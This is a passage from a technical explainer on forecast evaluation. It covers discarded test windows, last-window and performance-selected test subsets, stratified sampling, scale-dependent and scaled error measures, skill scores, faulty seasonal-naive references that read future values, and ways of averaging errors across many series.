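| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

Every network's error falls as the batch size increases. PatchTST's falls most, by 17% between batch sizes 1 and 512, compared with 9% for FEDformer. FEDformer has the lowest error when the test includes every window or omits only 17, but PatchTST overtakes it from batch size 64 upwards. At batch size 512, the test omits almost a fifth of its windows and the last three weeks of a four-month period.

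These figures can also be used to calculate the error on the discarded windows, assuming that only the test batch size changed. PatchTST's errors total about 1,070 over all 2,545 windows (2,545 × 0.4203) and 912 over the 2,432 windows that remain at batch size 128 (2,432 × 0.3750). The other 113 windows therefore have an average error of about 1.40, nearly four times the average for the rest. FEDformer's average error on the same 113 windows is about 0.84. PatchTST is therefore more accurate than FEDformer over most of the test period but much less accurate at the end, which a batch size of 128 excludes.

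The last windows are the furthest from the training data, so forecast errors tend to be largest there when a series drifts away from its past behaviour. Without such drift, the last windows need not be the hardest.

Discarding windows distorts scores most on small datasets. A batch size of 256 can discard up to 255 windows, which is 12% of the 2,161 windows in the hourly data but only 2% of the 10,801 windows in the 15-minute version, for forecasts of the same number of steps. *SparseTSF* (2024), which introduced a very small forecasting network, reports that the setting clearly improved results on ETTh1 and ETTh2 at large batch sizes and made little difference elsewhere. The paper also gives its results with the error corrected.

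Other researchers have avoided losing any test points. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, switched the setting off. *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2024) set the batch size for ETTh1 to 2,161 so that the whole test set fitted into one batch.

The problem persisted after it was discovered. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, inspected the official code of 16 forecasting models in September 2026. They traced the setting to Informer, an influential 2021 network whose code later projects copied. Nine of the 16 repositories now score every window, and a tenth, S-Mamba, has the setting on but loses no windows because its batch size is 1.

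The other six still discard the last batch by default: RTSF, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. RTSF's code predates the first report of the problem. Amplifier's was last changed in March 2026, two years after the *TFB* measurements appeared. The xPatch project keeps the setting for consistency with published baselines and directs readers to separate results obtained without it. Ait Yahia and colleagues chose the repositories for their relevance to small models, so six in 16 is not an estimate for the whole field.

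An effect of this size can exceed the differences that papers report between models. In a comparison that Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce, five of six models have average errors on ETTh2 between 0.334 and 0.347, a range of 0.013. Discarding 113 windows lowered PatchTST's error in the *TFB* test by 0.045. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first averages over four horizons and the second covers only one, but 0.045 is so much larger than 0.013 that any comparison of old results with corrected ones is unreliable.

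Readers can catch the error by counting the scored windows. If a test of T steps at horizon H, with a new window at every step, scores fewer than T − H + 1 windows, some are missing.

### Scoring only the last window

Other tests score only the final window. In *A Decoder-Only Foundation Model for Time-Series Forecasting*, Das, Kong and colleagues (2024) did this when they compared Google's TimesFM, a foundation model first described in 2023, with other methods on four electricity transformer datasets. One of those methods was LLMTime, also from 2023, which writes past values out as text and uses a large language model to continue the sequence. According to the paper, testing LLMTime from every origin would have required millions of tokens (the units of text that such models process and providers charge for), so the team followed LLMTime's own practice of using the last test window. They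 disclosed this and applied it to every method.

TimesFM had the lowest average MAE over eight tasks (four datasets, each at horizons of 96 and 192 steps), but PatchTST was close enough that the difference could have been chance. All the methods forecast the same points, so the choice of window did not favour TimesFM by design. The test's weakness is that it covers little of the data. At the 96-step horizon, it used only one of the 2,785 possible windows in each hourly dataset.

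The eight tasks also overlap, so they are not eight independent tests. The last 96 steps of a dataset are the second half of its last 192, and the four datasets come from only two transformers, each recorded hourly and every 15 minutes. The whole comparison is therefore based on the final eight days of two transformers. A thunderstorm or a repair in that period could have influenced all eight results.

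The end of the test period was also unusual in at least one dataset, ETTh2. It contains the windows on which PatchTST's error at a horizon of 336 hours was nearly four times its normal level. Code with drop_last on leaves out these final days, while a last-window test scores almost only those days. Two papers could therefore use the same dataset and official split but share almost no test points.

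Das and colleagues could have run a better test with the same amount of computation. Each dataset has seven variables, which LLMTime forecasts one at a time, so the eight tasks require 56 forecasts. Starting them on 56 different dates would have taken no more computation than starting them together, and a bad week would then have affected only a few. Das and colleagues could also have reported results from every origin for the methods that need less computation, alongside the last-window results. They used the original rolling test in a separate experiment on TimesFM's design, so it was feasible for their own model.

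Later versions of TimesFM have been tested more broadly. Qiao and colleagues recount that the rise of foundation models led to large benchmarks designed for them. Google has entered later versions in GIFT-Eval, and LiveHouse-TS tests TimesFM-2.5 on live data.

### Subsets built from model performance

Xu and colleagues faced the same cost problem in Fidel-TS, which also tests large language models. They built small test sets from 1% of the windows for traffic, 5% for the building data and 10% for the other datasets. To choose the windows, they first ran two cheaper models, PatchTST and FIATS, on the full test. PatchTST uses only numbers, while FIATS also uses text such as weather forecasts. They divided the windows into those where FIATS did much better than PatchTST and those where it did not, then sampled a fixed proportion of each group.

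Using models' errors to choose test points need not amount to the outcome-dependent selection that Lerch and colleagues warn about. If the tester takes 10% of each group, every window has the same chance of selection, and the sample keeps the groups' original proportions. Bias arises if the tester takes a larger share of one group and then averages all the errors without correcting for the unequal shares.

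Xu and colleagues compared their selection with purely random samples of three datasets and concluded that it introduced no significant bias. Their results for New York traffic speeds, given here as MSE, make that conclusion doubtful.

| Model and horizon | Full test | Random subset | Selected subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, 24 hours | 0.601 | 0.613 | 0.826 |
| FIATS, 24 hours | 0.407 | 0.397 | 0.387 |
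| PatchTST, 168 hours | 1.026 | 1.084 | 1.538 |
| FIATS, 168 hours | 0.644 | 0.730 | 0.700 |

At 24 hours, the random subset closely reproduces the full test. On the selected subset, PatchTST's error is 37% higher than on the full test, while the error of FIATS, the model that reads text, is slightly lower. FIATS's advantage therefore grows from 32% to 53%. An excess of windows where text helps would produce this pattern, but so could an unlucky draw. The full test covers only 87 of the 97 traffic sensors, but the other ten can't explain the difference, because PatchTST's error on them is only 0.611.

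The choice of test points also changes how models rank. Of the eight models that use only numbers, the foundation model Chronos has the lowest 24-hour error on the full test of German wind and solar output but the highest on the selected subset. On the same data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 has a lower error without text on the selected subset (0.113 against 0.130) and a lower error with text on the random subset (0.138 against 0.151). Whether text appears to help therefore depends on which subset the paper puts in its main table.

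The small test sets still allow a fair comparison of models on the windows they contain, but not with results from the full test, and close rankings on them mean little. Readers can see these problems because Xu and colleagues published both subsets.

### Drawing an honest subset

The first step is to use only the subset for a model only when necessary. If one model takes too much computation to run on every test point, the tester can still score the others on all of them, then compare all the models on the subset.

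The tester should choose the points by a written rule before any model has produced results. A random draw with a recorded seed (the number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable) is enough. Taking windows at regular intervals also works if the interval doesn't match a cycle in the data. With hourly data, every 24th window starts at the same time of day. Taking every 25th window instead covers every hour of the day and eventually every hour of the week.

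A plain random draw can still miss the rare large errors, so the tester should *stratify* by dividing the points into groups that are likely to differ in difficulty and sampling from each. The groups should be based on information available at the forecast origin, such as the season, the hour, a storm warning or how much the series has varied in the past week. Suppose that in the 1,000-point example a warning covers 100 points, including all ten with large errors. If the tester draws 25 points from those 100 and 25 from the other 900, the chance of missing every large error falls from 60% to 5%, with no extra forecasts.

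Because this design deliberately takes too many difficult points, the average has to correct for it by weighting each group by its share of the full test:

MSE = 0.1 × (MSE with a warning) + 0.9 × (MSE without)

The weighted MSE averages 0.1 × 40.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.99, which is the correct value. Without the weights, the MSE would average 20.95. If the warning turns out to be useless, the weighted MSE is somewhat less precise but still unbiased.

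All the models should forecast the same points, and the tester should publish the list. In *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) tested ways of finding useful past examples on six datasets at four horizons. For each combination of dataset and horizon, they fixed a list of up to 8,192 test cases, each a starting time paired with one variable, and used it for all the methods they compared. On a standard split, a dataset of 321 electricity customers has about 1.66 million cases at the shortest horizon, so the list covers roughly 0.5% of them. That can be enough if the cases are spread over many dates, but cases close together in time add less to the effective sample size.

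Publishing the list of test points lets other researchers score a new model on the same points and check that none were left out. They can also see whether a model returned no usable forecast for some points, in which case the comparison needs the methods for forecasters who skip targets.

The score also needs an interval that shows how far it might be from the result on the full test. The usual formula calculates this interval from the spread of the sampled losses, and it fails when the sample contains no large errors. In the 1,000-point example, 60% of samples consist of 50 identical errors of 1. The spread within each of these samples is zero, so the formula gives a zero-width interval around the wrong score.

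A more careful limit accounts for how common large errors could be without appearing in the sample. If a fraction p of the points have large errors, the probability that 50 random points include none of them is about (1 − p)⁵⁰, which drops below 5% only when p exceeds 5.8%. If errors can be as large as 20, a sample with an RMSE of 1.0 is therefore compatible with a true RMSE of up to about 4.9. The tester has to estimate the figure of 20 from other evidence, such as the largest errors in earlier years.

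The naive forecast can supply some of that evidence. It takes little computation, so the tester can run it on every point and compare its error on the subset with its error on the full test. In the earlier example of 250 trading days, its RMSE was twice as high over the year as on the 20 calm days. Doubling the model's RMSE of 0.55 on the calm days gives 1.10, its true RMSE for the year. The correction is exact in this example because the model was 10% worse than the naive forecast on every day. A model that is accurate on calm days but inaccurate during crashes would still look better than it is, and the tester could detect this only by scoring it on some turbulent days.

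## Choosing the error measure and the reference forecast

After choosing which points to score, the tester has to summarize the errors in a number that other people can interpret. The usual choice is the RMSE. Its size depends on the units of the data, which makes some comparisons badly misleading.

### What a change of units can and cannot do

Multiplying the data and the forecasts by a constant c changes the RMSE to

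√((1/n) Σ (c eₜ)²) = |c| × RMSE

Changing the units multiplies every model's RMSE by the same factor, so on one series and one fixed set of test points it can't alter which model has the lower RMSE, or by what percentage. Adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to kelvins, doesn't change the RMSE, because the constant cancels when the forecast is subtracted from the actual value.

Unlike a change of units, taking logarithms can change which forecast is closer to the actual value. Suppose the actual value is 100. A forecast of 60 misses by 40 and a forecast of 150 misses by 50, so 60 is closer. On a logarithmic scale, the error depends only on the ratio between the forecast and the actual value. The forecast of 60 is too low by a factor of 1.67 and the forecast of 150 is too high by a factor of 1.5, so 150 is closer.

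The RMSE misleads when a reader compares it with a figure from another dataset, period or paper, or has nothing to compare it with. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that the MSE and MAE work well for optimising forecasts of an individual series but are less suitable for comparisons across series without some normalisation. Many papers normalise their data, but the usual method doesn't solve the problem.

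### Why standardised errors are not comparable either

Papers on long-range forecasting with neural networks usually report errors on standardised data. As Ait Yahia and colleagues describe, researchers subtract the mean of the training data from each variable, divide by the standard deviation of the training data, and calculate the MSE on the result. The mean cancels, which leaves

standardised MSE = MSE / σ²

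where σ² is the variance of the training data. The units are gone, and a value of 1 has a rough meaning. It is about the error of a forecaster who always predicts the training mean, provided the test period resembles the training data.

However, σ² measures how widely a series ranged during training, which may be very different from how hard it is to forecast. Figures from Ait Yahia and colleagues show the difference. They used least squares to fit linear formulas that forecast the next 96 or 720 values from the last 720. The Traffic dataset records how busy roads are each hour at 862 sensors, and its reference forecast repeats the last day. Exchange contains eight daily exchange rates, and its reference forecast repeats the last value.

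| Dataset and horizon | Linear model, MSE | Reference, MSE | Model compared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 96 hours | 0.385 | 1.217 | 68% lower |
| Traffic, 720 hours | 0.449 | 1.185 | 62% lower |
| Exchange, 96 days | 0.084 | 0.081 | 4% higher |
| Exchange, 720 days | 0.916 | 0.810 | 13% higher |

At horizon 96, the model forecasts exchange rates less accurately than repeating the last value would, even though its error on them is less than a quarter of its error on traffic. A reader who saw only the model's errors would think the exchange-rate forecast was the better one. At 720 days, its exchange-rate error of 0.916 still looks slightly better than predicting the mean, but repeating the last value beats it by a wider margin.

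A random walk shows why exchange rates produce such small numbers. Over n steps, the variance of a random walk's values averages about n/6 times the variance of a single step. The last-value forecast's expected squared error k steps ahead is k times the single-step variance, so its standardised MSE is about 6k/n. Exchange has roughly 5,300 training days, so a pure random walk of that length would give about 0.055 when averaged over horizons of 1 to 96 days and 0.41 over 1 to 720 days. The actual figures for the last-value forecast, 0.081 and 0.810, are larger but of the same order. Doubling the training history would halve the random-walk figures, even though the forecasts would be no more accurate.

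### Scaled errors, relative errors and skill scores

To find out whether an error is small for the data in question, the tester has to compare it with the error of another forecast. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by the naive forecast's average one-step error on the training data. For a training series of n values, the mean absolute scaled error is

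MASE = MAE / Q, with Q = (1/(n − 1)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|

where the sum runs from the second value to the last. The root mean squared scaled error does the same with squares:

RMSSE = √(MSE / Q₂), with Q₂ = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)²

For data with a season of m steps, yₜ₋ₘ replaces yₜ₋₁ and the average covers n − m terms.

A *relative error* uses the test data instead. It divides the model's error at one test point by the reference forecast's error at the same point. The tester can also average first and divide afterwards, which gives the *relative MAE* or relative RMSE. A skill score expresses such a ratio as an improvement. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, give the general formula

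s = (A_f − A_r) / (A_p − A_r)

where A_f is the accuracy of the forecast, A_r that of the reference and A_p that of a perfect forecast. A perfect forecast has an error of zero, so for error measures this reduces to s = 1 − A_f/A_r.

A small example shows how far these measures can differ. The training series is 20, 22, 21, 24, 22. Its changes are 2, −1, 3 and −2, so Q is 2 and Q₂ is 4.5. The next three values are 25, 24 and 28. A model's one-step-ahead forecasts are 23, 24 and 26, and the naive forecasts are 22, 25 and 24. The model's absolute errors are 2, 0 and 2, and the naive absolute errors are 3, 1 and 4.

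| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MASE | 1.33 / 2 | 0.67 |
| RMSSE | √(2.67 / 4.5) | 0.77 |
| Average relative error | (2/3 + 0/1 + 2/4) / 3 | 0.39 |
| Relative MAE | 1.33 / 2.67 | 0.50 |
| Skill score from MAE | 1 − 1.33 / 2.67 | 50% |
| Skill score from RMSE | 1 − 1.63 / 2.94 | 45% |
| Skill score from MSE | 1 − 2.67 / 8.67 | 69% |

The same three forecasts have a skill of 45%, 50% or 69%, depending on the error measure, so a skill score means little unless the author names the measure. Switching from RMSE to MSE always increases a positive skill score. If a model's RMSE is 10% lower than the reference forecast's, its MSE is 19% lower, because 0.9² is 0.81.

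The MASE of 0.67 is less favourable than the relative MAE of 0.50 because the naive forecast did worse in the test than in the training data. The difference can also flatter the model, because scaling by past errors removes the units but does not correct for an easy test period. In the earlier example of 250 trading days, the naive forecast's RMSE was 1.0 over the full year and 0.50 on the 20 calm days, when the model's was 0.55. If the training data contain the same mix of calm and turbulent days as the full year, the model's RMSSE on the calm days is 0.55, which is as misleading as the raw RMSE. The skill score is 1 − 0.55/0.50, or −10%, which correctly shows that the model did worse than the naive forecast on those days.

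An MASE below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model was more accurate than the naive forecast in the test. When forecasts reach more than one step ahead, a model can also have an MASE above 1 without being less accurate than the naive forecast. On a random walk, the naive forecast is the best available, yet its RMSSE sixteen steps ahead is about 4. Hyndman and Koehler accordingly interpret an MASE of 2 as meaning that the errors are about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors on the training data.

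*IND-Eval* avoids this ambiguity by dividing each model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same test. For a single series, the historical denominators cancel, leaving the relative MAE.

### When the denominator is too small or unrepresentative

Every ratio becomes unstable when its denominator approaches zero. Hyndman and Koehler applied the common measures to three ordinary series: one from a well-known forecasting competition, monthly returns on Disney shares, and monthly sales of a lubricant. The sales and returns include exact zeros, and the competition series has equal consecutive values. Relative and percentage errors came out infinite or undefined. Of the measures compared, only the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) worked on all three series.

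Relative errors at single points are unreliable even when the reference's error is never exactly zero. If the model's errors and the reference's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average never converges, however many test points there are. Dividing the model's average error by the reference's average error is much safer, because a single near-perfect reference forecast no longer dominates the result. This method still fails in a very short test. If the price barely moves for five days, the naive forecast might miss by 0.01 on average and a reasonable model by 0.05, which is a skill score of −400%.

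The MASE handles zeros in the test data more safely, but it depends on the training history. If a series never changed during training, Q is 0 and the MASE is undefined. In *Forecast Error Measures*, Davydenko and Fildes (2016) warn that very small denominators are likely when the series is short. Take a product with four months of sales, 100, 100, 101 and 100. Q is 0.67, so a later miss of 10 units gives a scaled error of 15. The same miss on a product whose sales usually change by 10 units a month gives a scaled error of 1. An unusually turbulent history has the opposite effect. A model of electricity prices trained on the European energy crisis and tested on a calmer year would have a large Q and therefore a flatteringly low MASE.

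The MASE is still useful despite these weaknesses. Franses (2015) shows in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that, unlike various other measures, it satisfies the assumptions of the standard tests for equal forecast accuracy.

Percentage errors have a worse problem. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value:

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |eₜ / yₜ|

A forecast that misses by 2 units has a percentage error of 2% when the actual value is 100 and 200% when it is 1. Davydenko and Fildes examined 412 product series from a consumer goods manufacturer and often found percentage errors above 100%, many of them only because sales were low that month.

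Even when the actual values are far from zero, the MAPE is biased towards forecasts that are too low. Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example in which demand is equally likely to take any value between 10 and 50. A forecast of 30 has the smallest expected absolute error, 10 units, and a MAPE of about 44%. A forecast of 22 has an expected absolute error of 11.6 units but a MAPE of only 38%. The lowest MAPE comes from a forecast of √(10 × 50), or about 22.4. A company that picks its forecasting method by MAPE will therefore tend to run short of stock.

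### How a weak reference flatters

A skill score is only as informative as its reference. Suppose a series fluctuates around a stable mean with variance σ², and the correlation between the last observed value and the value to be forecast is γ. The three simplest forecasts then have these errors:

| Forecast | RMSE | RMSE when γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | σ√(2(1 − γ)) | 1.26σ |
| Long-run mean | σ | 1.00σ |
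| Mean + γ × (last value − mean) | σ√(1 − γ²) | 0.98σ |

With γ = 0.2, a model that predicts the same number every day has a skill score of 21% against the last value, but −2% against the mixture in the bottom row. When γ is close to 1, the mixture is nearly the same as the last value, so it is a sensible reference for both low and high γ. Mayer and Yang describe this kind of mixture as the standard reference in solar forecasting.

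The reference forecast for seasonal data has to follow the right cycle. On hourly and finer data, repeating the last value ignores the time of day. *IND-Eval* finds that the last-value forecast has 2.05 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier, on its electricity data, 1.74 times on solar power and 1.28 times on transformer data. A model that halved the last-value error on the electricity data would therefore only about match the seasonal naive. These ratios understate the gap on hourly and finer data, because they also include daily and weekly versions, where the benchmark's seasonal naive is the last-value forecast.

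The Traffic result has the same weakness. Its reference repeats the last day, but traffic also has a weekly cycle, so on a Friday night it predicts a Friday rush hour for Saturday and Sunday. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, repeated the last full week instead and got an MSE of 0.519 at the same horizon, less than half the daily copy's 1.217. They used only the first 20 sensors, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. If the weekly copy did equally well on all 862 sensors, the linear model's advantage would shrink from 68% to 26%. On the same 20 sensors, six neural networks given the previous 96 hours averaged 0.434, still 16% below the weekly copy.

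The best measurement of how often researchers choose weak comparisons comes from fluid simulation. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed studies that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. They judged that 60 of the 76 articles claiming to outperform a standard method (79%) had compared against a weak one.

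One common mistake was to compare a fast but rough neural network with a standard solver running at full precision. A standard solver can also run on a coarser grid, which makes it faster and less accurate, so a fair comparison has to be made at either equal accuracy or equal running time. Otherwise, as McGreivy and Hakim point out, a method could appear orders of magnitude faster than itself. The other mistake was to compare with an inefficient solver when much faster solvers existed.

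McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. In nine cases the stronger solver was at least 100 times faster than the one originally used, and in seven it beat the machine-learning method. They mostly picked highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the field. The studies also measured speed at a given accuracy, not forecast error, so the 79% can't be applied to forecasting. But articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, as one would expect if weak references inflate results.

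In forecasting, the more basic problem is that the reference is often missing. Ait Yahia and colleagues note that papers on the standard long-range benchmarks almost never report the seasonal naive, and Saqur and colleagues want every submission of a deep-learning forecaster to include simple and classical methods suited to its data. Such a requirement would also help some new models. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that even very small linear models had errors 21% to 38% below the seasonal naive on all four transformer datasets, which is better evidence of forecasting ability than a low standardised MSE.

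### References that read the future

A simple reference can also be wrong because of a coding error. To repeat the last season of length L, programmers often write the forecast h steps ahead as

ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₊ₕ₋L

This is correct up to h = L. Beyond that, t + h − L lies after the forecast origin t, so the code copies values that haven't happened yet. Take hourly data with a daily season and an origin at midnight on Sunday night. The forecast for 9 a.m. on Tuesday should repeat 9 a.m. on Sunday, but this formula uses 9 a.m. on Monday. Cakiroglu and colleagues calculate that with L = 24 and a horizon of 336 hours, 93% of the forecast values come from the future. The correct version keeps repeating the last observed season:

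ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₋L₊₁₊((h−1) mod L)

On ETTh2, the faulty copy had an error 15% below that of the trained networks, while the correct copy's error was 6% above theirs. Cakiroglu and colleagues had made this mistake and noticed it when a procedure for choosing the best L picked 2 for every smooth variable, since copying the actual value from two steps before the target predicts such a variable very accurately.

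A faulty reference of this kind is too strong, so it makes a good model look useless. This exaggerates the evidence when a paper's main claim is that a simple copying rule beats neural networks.

### Forecasting the mean or the median

Measures also differ in which forecast they favour. Suppose the future value Y is uncertain and the forecaster has to name one number f. The expected squared error is

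E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − f)²

where μ is the mean of Y, so the best choice is the mean. For absolute error, raising f slightly increases the miss whenever Y falls below f and reduces it whenever Y falls above. The two effects balance when both outcomes are equally likely, so the best choice is the median.

The mean and median are the same for symmetric distributions but can be far apart for skewed ones. The spare part from the earlier example, with demand for 10 units on one day in ten, has a mean demand of 1 and a median of 0. A constant forecast of 0 has an MAE of 1.0 and an MSE of 10, while a constant forecast of 1 has a higher MAE, 1.8, but a lower MSE, 9. Anyone who selects a forecasting method for this part by MAE will therefore choose one that predicts no demand.

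The choice of error measure can also reverse the ranking in real comparisons. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 96 hours, Cakiroglu and colleagues compared a forecast that copied the last day with six networks that were given only 12 hours of history. The networks had the lower MSE, 0.359 against 0.391, but the copy had the lower MAE, 0.380 against 0.387.

Mayer and Yang measured the size of the conflict in solar power forecasts. They compared 32,400 sets of day-ahead forecasts for one year, each set made with a different chain of physical models, and no set had both the lowest MAE and the lowest RMSE. The set with the lowest RMSE had an RMSE skill score of 36.13%, and the set with the lowest MAE had 33.65%. That gap of 2.5 percentage points is more than a quarter of the gap between the best RMSE skill score and the worst, which was 27.26%.

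Most of the gap came from calibration, meaning how far the forecasts spread around their average and whether they were too high or too low overall. Mayer and Yang calculated the skill each set would have after the best linear correction for squared error:

potential skill = 1 − √((1 − ρ²) / (1 − γ²))

Here ρ is the correlation between forecasts and actual values, and γ is again the correlation between the last known value and the target. The scores became 36.42% and 36.07%, which closed about six sevenths of the gap. Unlike plain correlation, this measure doesn't reward a lagging forecast, because a copy of the last value has ρ = γ and a potential skill of zero. But it ignores bias. A forecast that is always 50 units too high gets the same score as it would without that bias, so potential skill can't replace measuring the actual error of the forecasts that users would receive.

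A test is unfair if its error measure matches the loss used to train one model but not the loss used to train the others. Hewamalage and colleagues found papers that trained only the proposed model to minimise absolute error and all its competitors to minimise squared error, then ranked all the models by MAE. Minimising squared error trains the competitors to forecast the mean, but MAE favours forecasts of the median.

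Transforming the data can unintentionally change whether a model forecasts the mean or the median. Davydenko and Fildes note that a model fitted to the logarithm of sales produces forecasts suited to absolute error once the analyst converts them back to sales. When the logarithms are symmetrically distributed, their mean is also their median, and converting back preserves medians but not means. If the logarithm of sales is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of sales is 1.65 times the median. Scoring the uncorrected forecasts by RMSE would make the model look worse than it needs to.

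### When the RMSE is the right choice

The RMSE is the right measure when large misses cost disproportionately more than small ones. For example, a grid operator may cover a small shortfall with power stations that are already running but have to start expensive reserves for a large one. The MSE gives the same ranking of forecasts.

Squared error also suits forecasts that someone will add up. The mean of a total is the sum of the means, but this is not generally true of medians. If 100 shops each have the demand for spare parts described above, their median forecasts add up to zero, while the average total demand is 100 units a day. A warehouse that supplies all of them needs forecasts of the mean, which the MSE and RMSE favour.

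The arguments against scale-dependence don't apply in either case, as long as the tester compares models on the same series and points and reports a reference forecast beside them. When the RMSE is a poor choice, it is usually because the user needs something other than the mean. Mayer and Yang mention that regional power grids in China penalise errors in solar forecasts under four different schemes, so identical solar farms could need different forecasts in different regions.

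### Choosing the measure and the reference step by step

1. Write down what a miss costs the person who will use the forecast. If the cost rises in proportion to the miss, use the MAE. If it rises faster, or if users will add the forecasts up, use the RMSE. If running short costs more than having too much, neither measure fits, and the tester should calculate the cost directly.

2. Train every model for that measure, including the competitors. If retraining isn't possible, correct the forecasts using data from before the test period. If that isn't possible either, state which loss each model was trained on.

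3. Pick the reference before the test. Try the last value, the long-run mean, a mixture of the two, and a copy of each plausible season on data from before the test period, then keep the one with the lowest error. *IND-Eval* has a useful rule for the season on industrial data: there must be a physical or calendar cycle, it must fit into the history that the model can see, and it must be visible in the data. If some forecasting method is already in use, add it as a second reference.

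4. Check the reference's code. Replace every value after the forecast origin with nonsense and run it again. If any forecast changes, the code is reading the future. Run this check at a horizon longer than the season, since the error doesn't appear at shorter ones.

5. Score the model and the reference on the same test points, and report both raw errors in the original units along with the skill score. The raw errors let a reader calculate any other ratio, and they show whether a spectacular skill score comes from a reference error close to zero.

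6. Report the MASE or RMSSE as well if readers need to relate the errors to the series' past. Give the season and the dates behind the denominator, and recalculate it on another stretch of the history. If it changes a lot, so does the meaning of the score.

7. Use the MAPE only if all values are far from zero and the cost of a miss really depends on its percentage. Otherwise, if an audience expects percentages, divide the MAE by the average actual value over the test period, which a few small values can't distort. This still requires an average well above zero, and figures from periods with different averages aren't comparable.

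## Averaging errors across many series

A retailer may forecast thousands of products, and a benchmark may combine electricity, rainfall and web traffic, so the tester has to combine many errors into one number. The series with the largest values then tend to have the most effect on the result. Changing the units of one series can therefore change which of two models has the lower overall RMSE, which can't happen when there is only one series.

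### One large series and 99 small ones

Suppose a company forecasts 100 products over the same days. On one large product, the model misses by 90 units every day and the naive forecast by 100. On each of the other 99, the model misses by 2 units and the naive forecast by 1. The *pooled RMSE* puts all the errors into one formula:

Model: √((90² + 99 × 2²) / 100) = 9.22

Naive: √((100² + 99 × 1²) / 100) = 10.05

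The model looks 8% better, although it doubles the error on 99 of the 100 products. To see why, write mᵢ and nᵢ for the model's and the naive forecast's RMSE on series i. The ratio of the two pooled MSEs is then

Σ mᵢ² / Σ nᵢ² = Σ wᵢ (mᵢ/nᵢ)², with wᵢ = nᵢ² / Σ nⱼ²

This is a weighted average of the squared error ratios, with each series weighted by its share of the naive forecast's squared error. The large product has a weight of 10,000/10,099, or 99%. The model's errors on the small products could grow to 4.4 units, more than four times the naive forecast's, and the model would still have a lower pooled RMSE than the naive forecast.

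If the company instead records the large product in thousands of units, the misses on it become 0.09 for the model and 0.1 for the naive forecast, and the pooled RMSEs become 1.99 and 1.00. Although the forecasts are the same, the model's pooled RMSE has gone from 8% lower than the naive forecast's to about twice as high.

The M-competition of 1982 compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) recounts that one researcher named a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE, but another then showed that five series dominated the RMSE rankings. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) likewise attributes good MSE results in the competition to a small number of series and the effects of scale.

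### What each average is good for

Other averages of the same 100 products give very different results:

| Average | Model | Naive | Use it to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RMSE | 9.22 | 10.05 | how large the errors are if big misses count extra |
| Pooled MAE | 2.88 | 1.99 | how many units of error there are per product |
| Error ratio weighted by revenue, if the large product earns half | 1.45 | 1 | how the model does on a typical dollar of sales |
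| Geometric mean of the error ratios | 1.98 | 1 | how the model does on a typical product |
| Mean rank | 1.99 | 1.01 | which method usually wins |

The weighted ratio is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.45. The large product would have to earn more than 91% of the revenue for this average to fall below 1. Instead of ratios, the tester can calculate a scaled error such as the MASE for each series and average these errors, with or without weights.

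Averaging ranks instead of errors removes the units. Xue and colleagues do this in QuitoBench, ranking ten models on each series. Chronos-2 comes second, with a mean rank of 3.36, but fifth by mean MAE. PatchTST has a lower mean MAE than Chronos-2 (0.299 against 0.314) but a worse mean rank (4.35), so Chronos-2 places higher on a typical series despite its larger average error.

Ranks also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose method A beats method B on three of five series, so their mean ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. Now add a method C that comes last on those three series and between B and A on the other two. A's mean rank rises to 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither method's forecasts have changed. Hyndman and Koehler left ranks out of *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* for this reason and because ranks don't show how large the errors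 are.

### Why ratios need a geometric mean

Suppose a model halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios of the model's error to the naive error are 0.5 and 2, and their ordinary average is 1.25, so the model looks 25% worse than the naive forecast. Dividing the naive error by the model's error instead gives ratios of 2 and 0.5. These also average 1.25, which leads to the contradictory conclusion that the naive forecast is 25% worse than the model.

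The *geometric mean* multiplies the n ratios and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms:

G = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n) = exp((1/n) Σ ln rᵢ)

For 0.5 and 2 it is exactly 1. It also makes the order of the models independent of the reference. If aᵢ, bᵢ and nᵢ are the errors of models A and B and the reference, then

G_A / G_B = exp((1/n) Σ [ln(aᵢ/nᵢ) − ln(bᵢ/nᵢ)]) = exp((1/n) Σ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ))

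and the reference has cancelled. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, use the geometric mean for both reasons. The method is also in current use in finance. *DPAL* (2026) averages MSE ratios geometrically over 120 combinations of dataset, model and horizon, because a plain average of MSEs would favour the datasets with the largest numbers.

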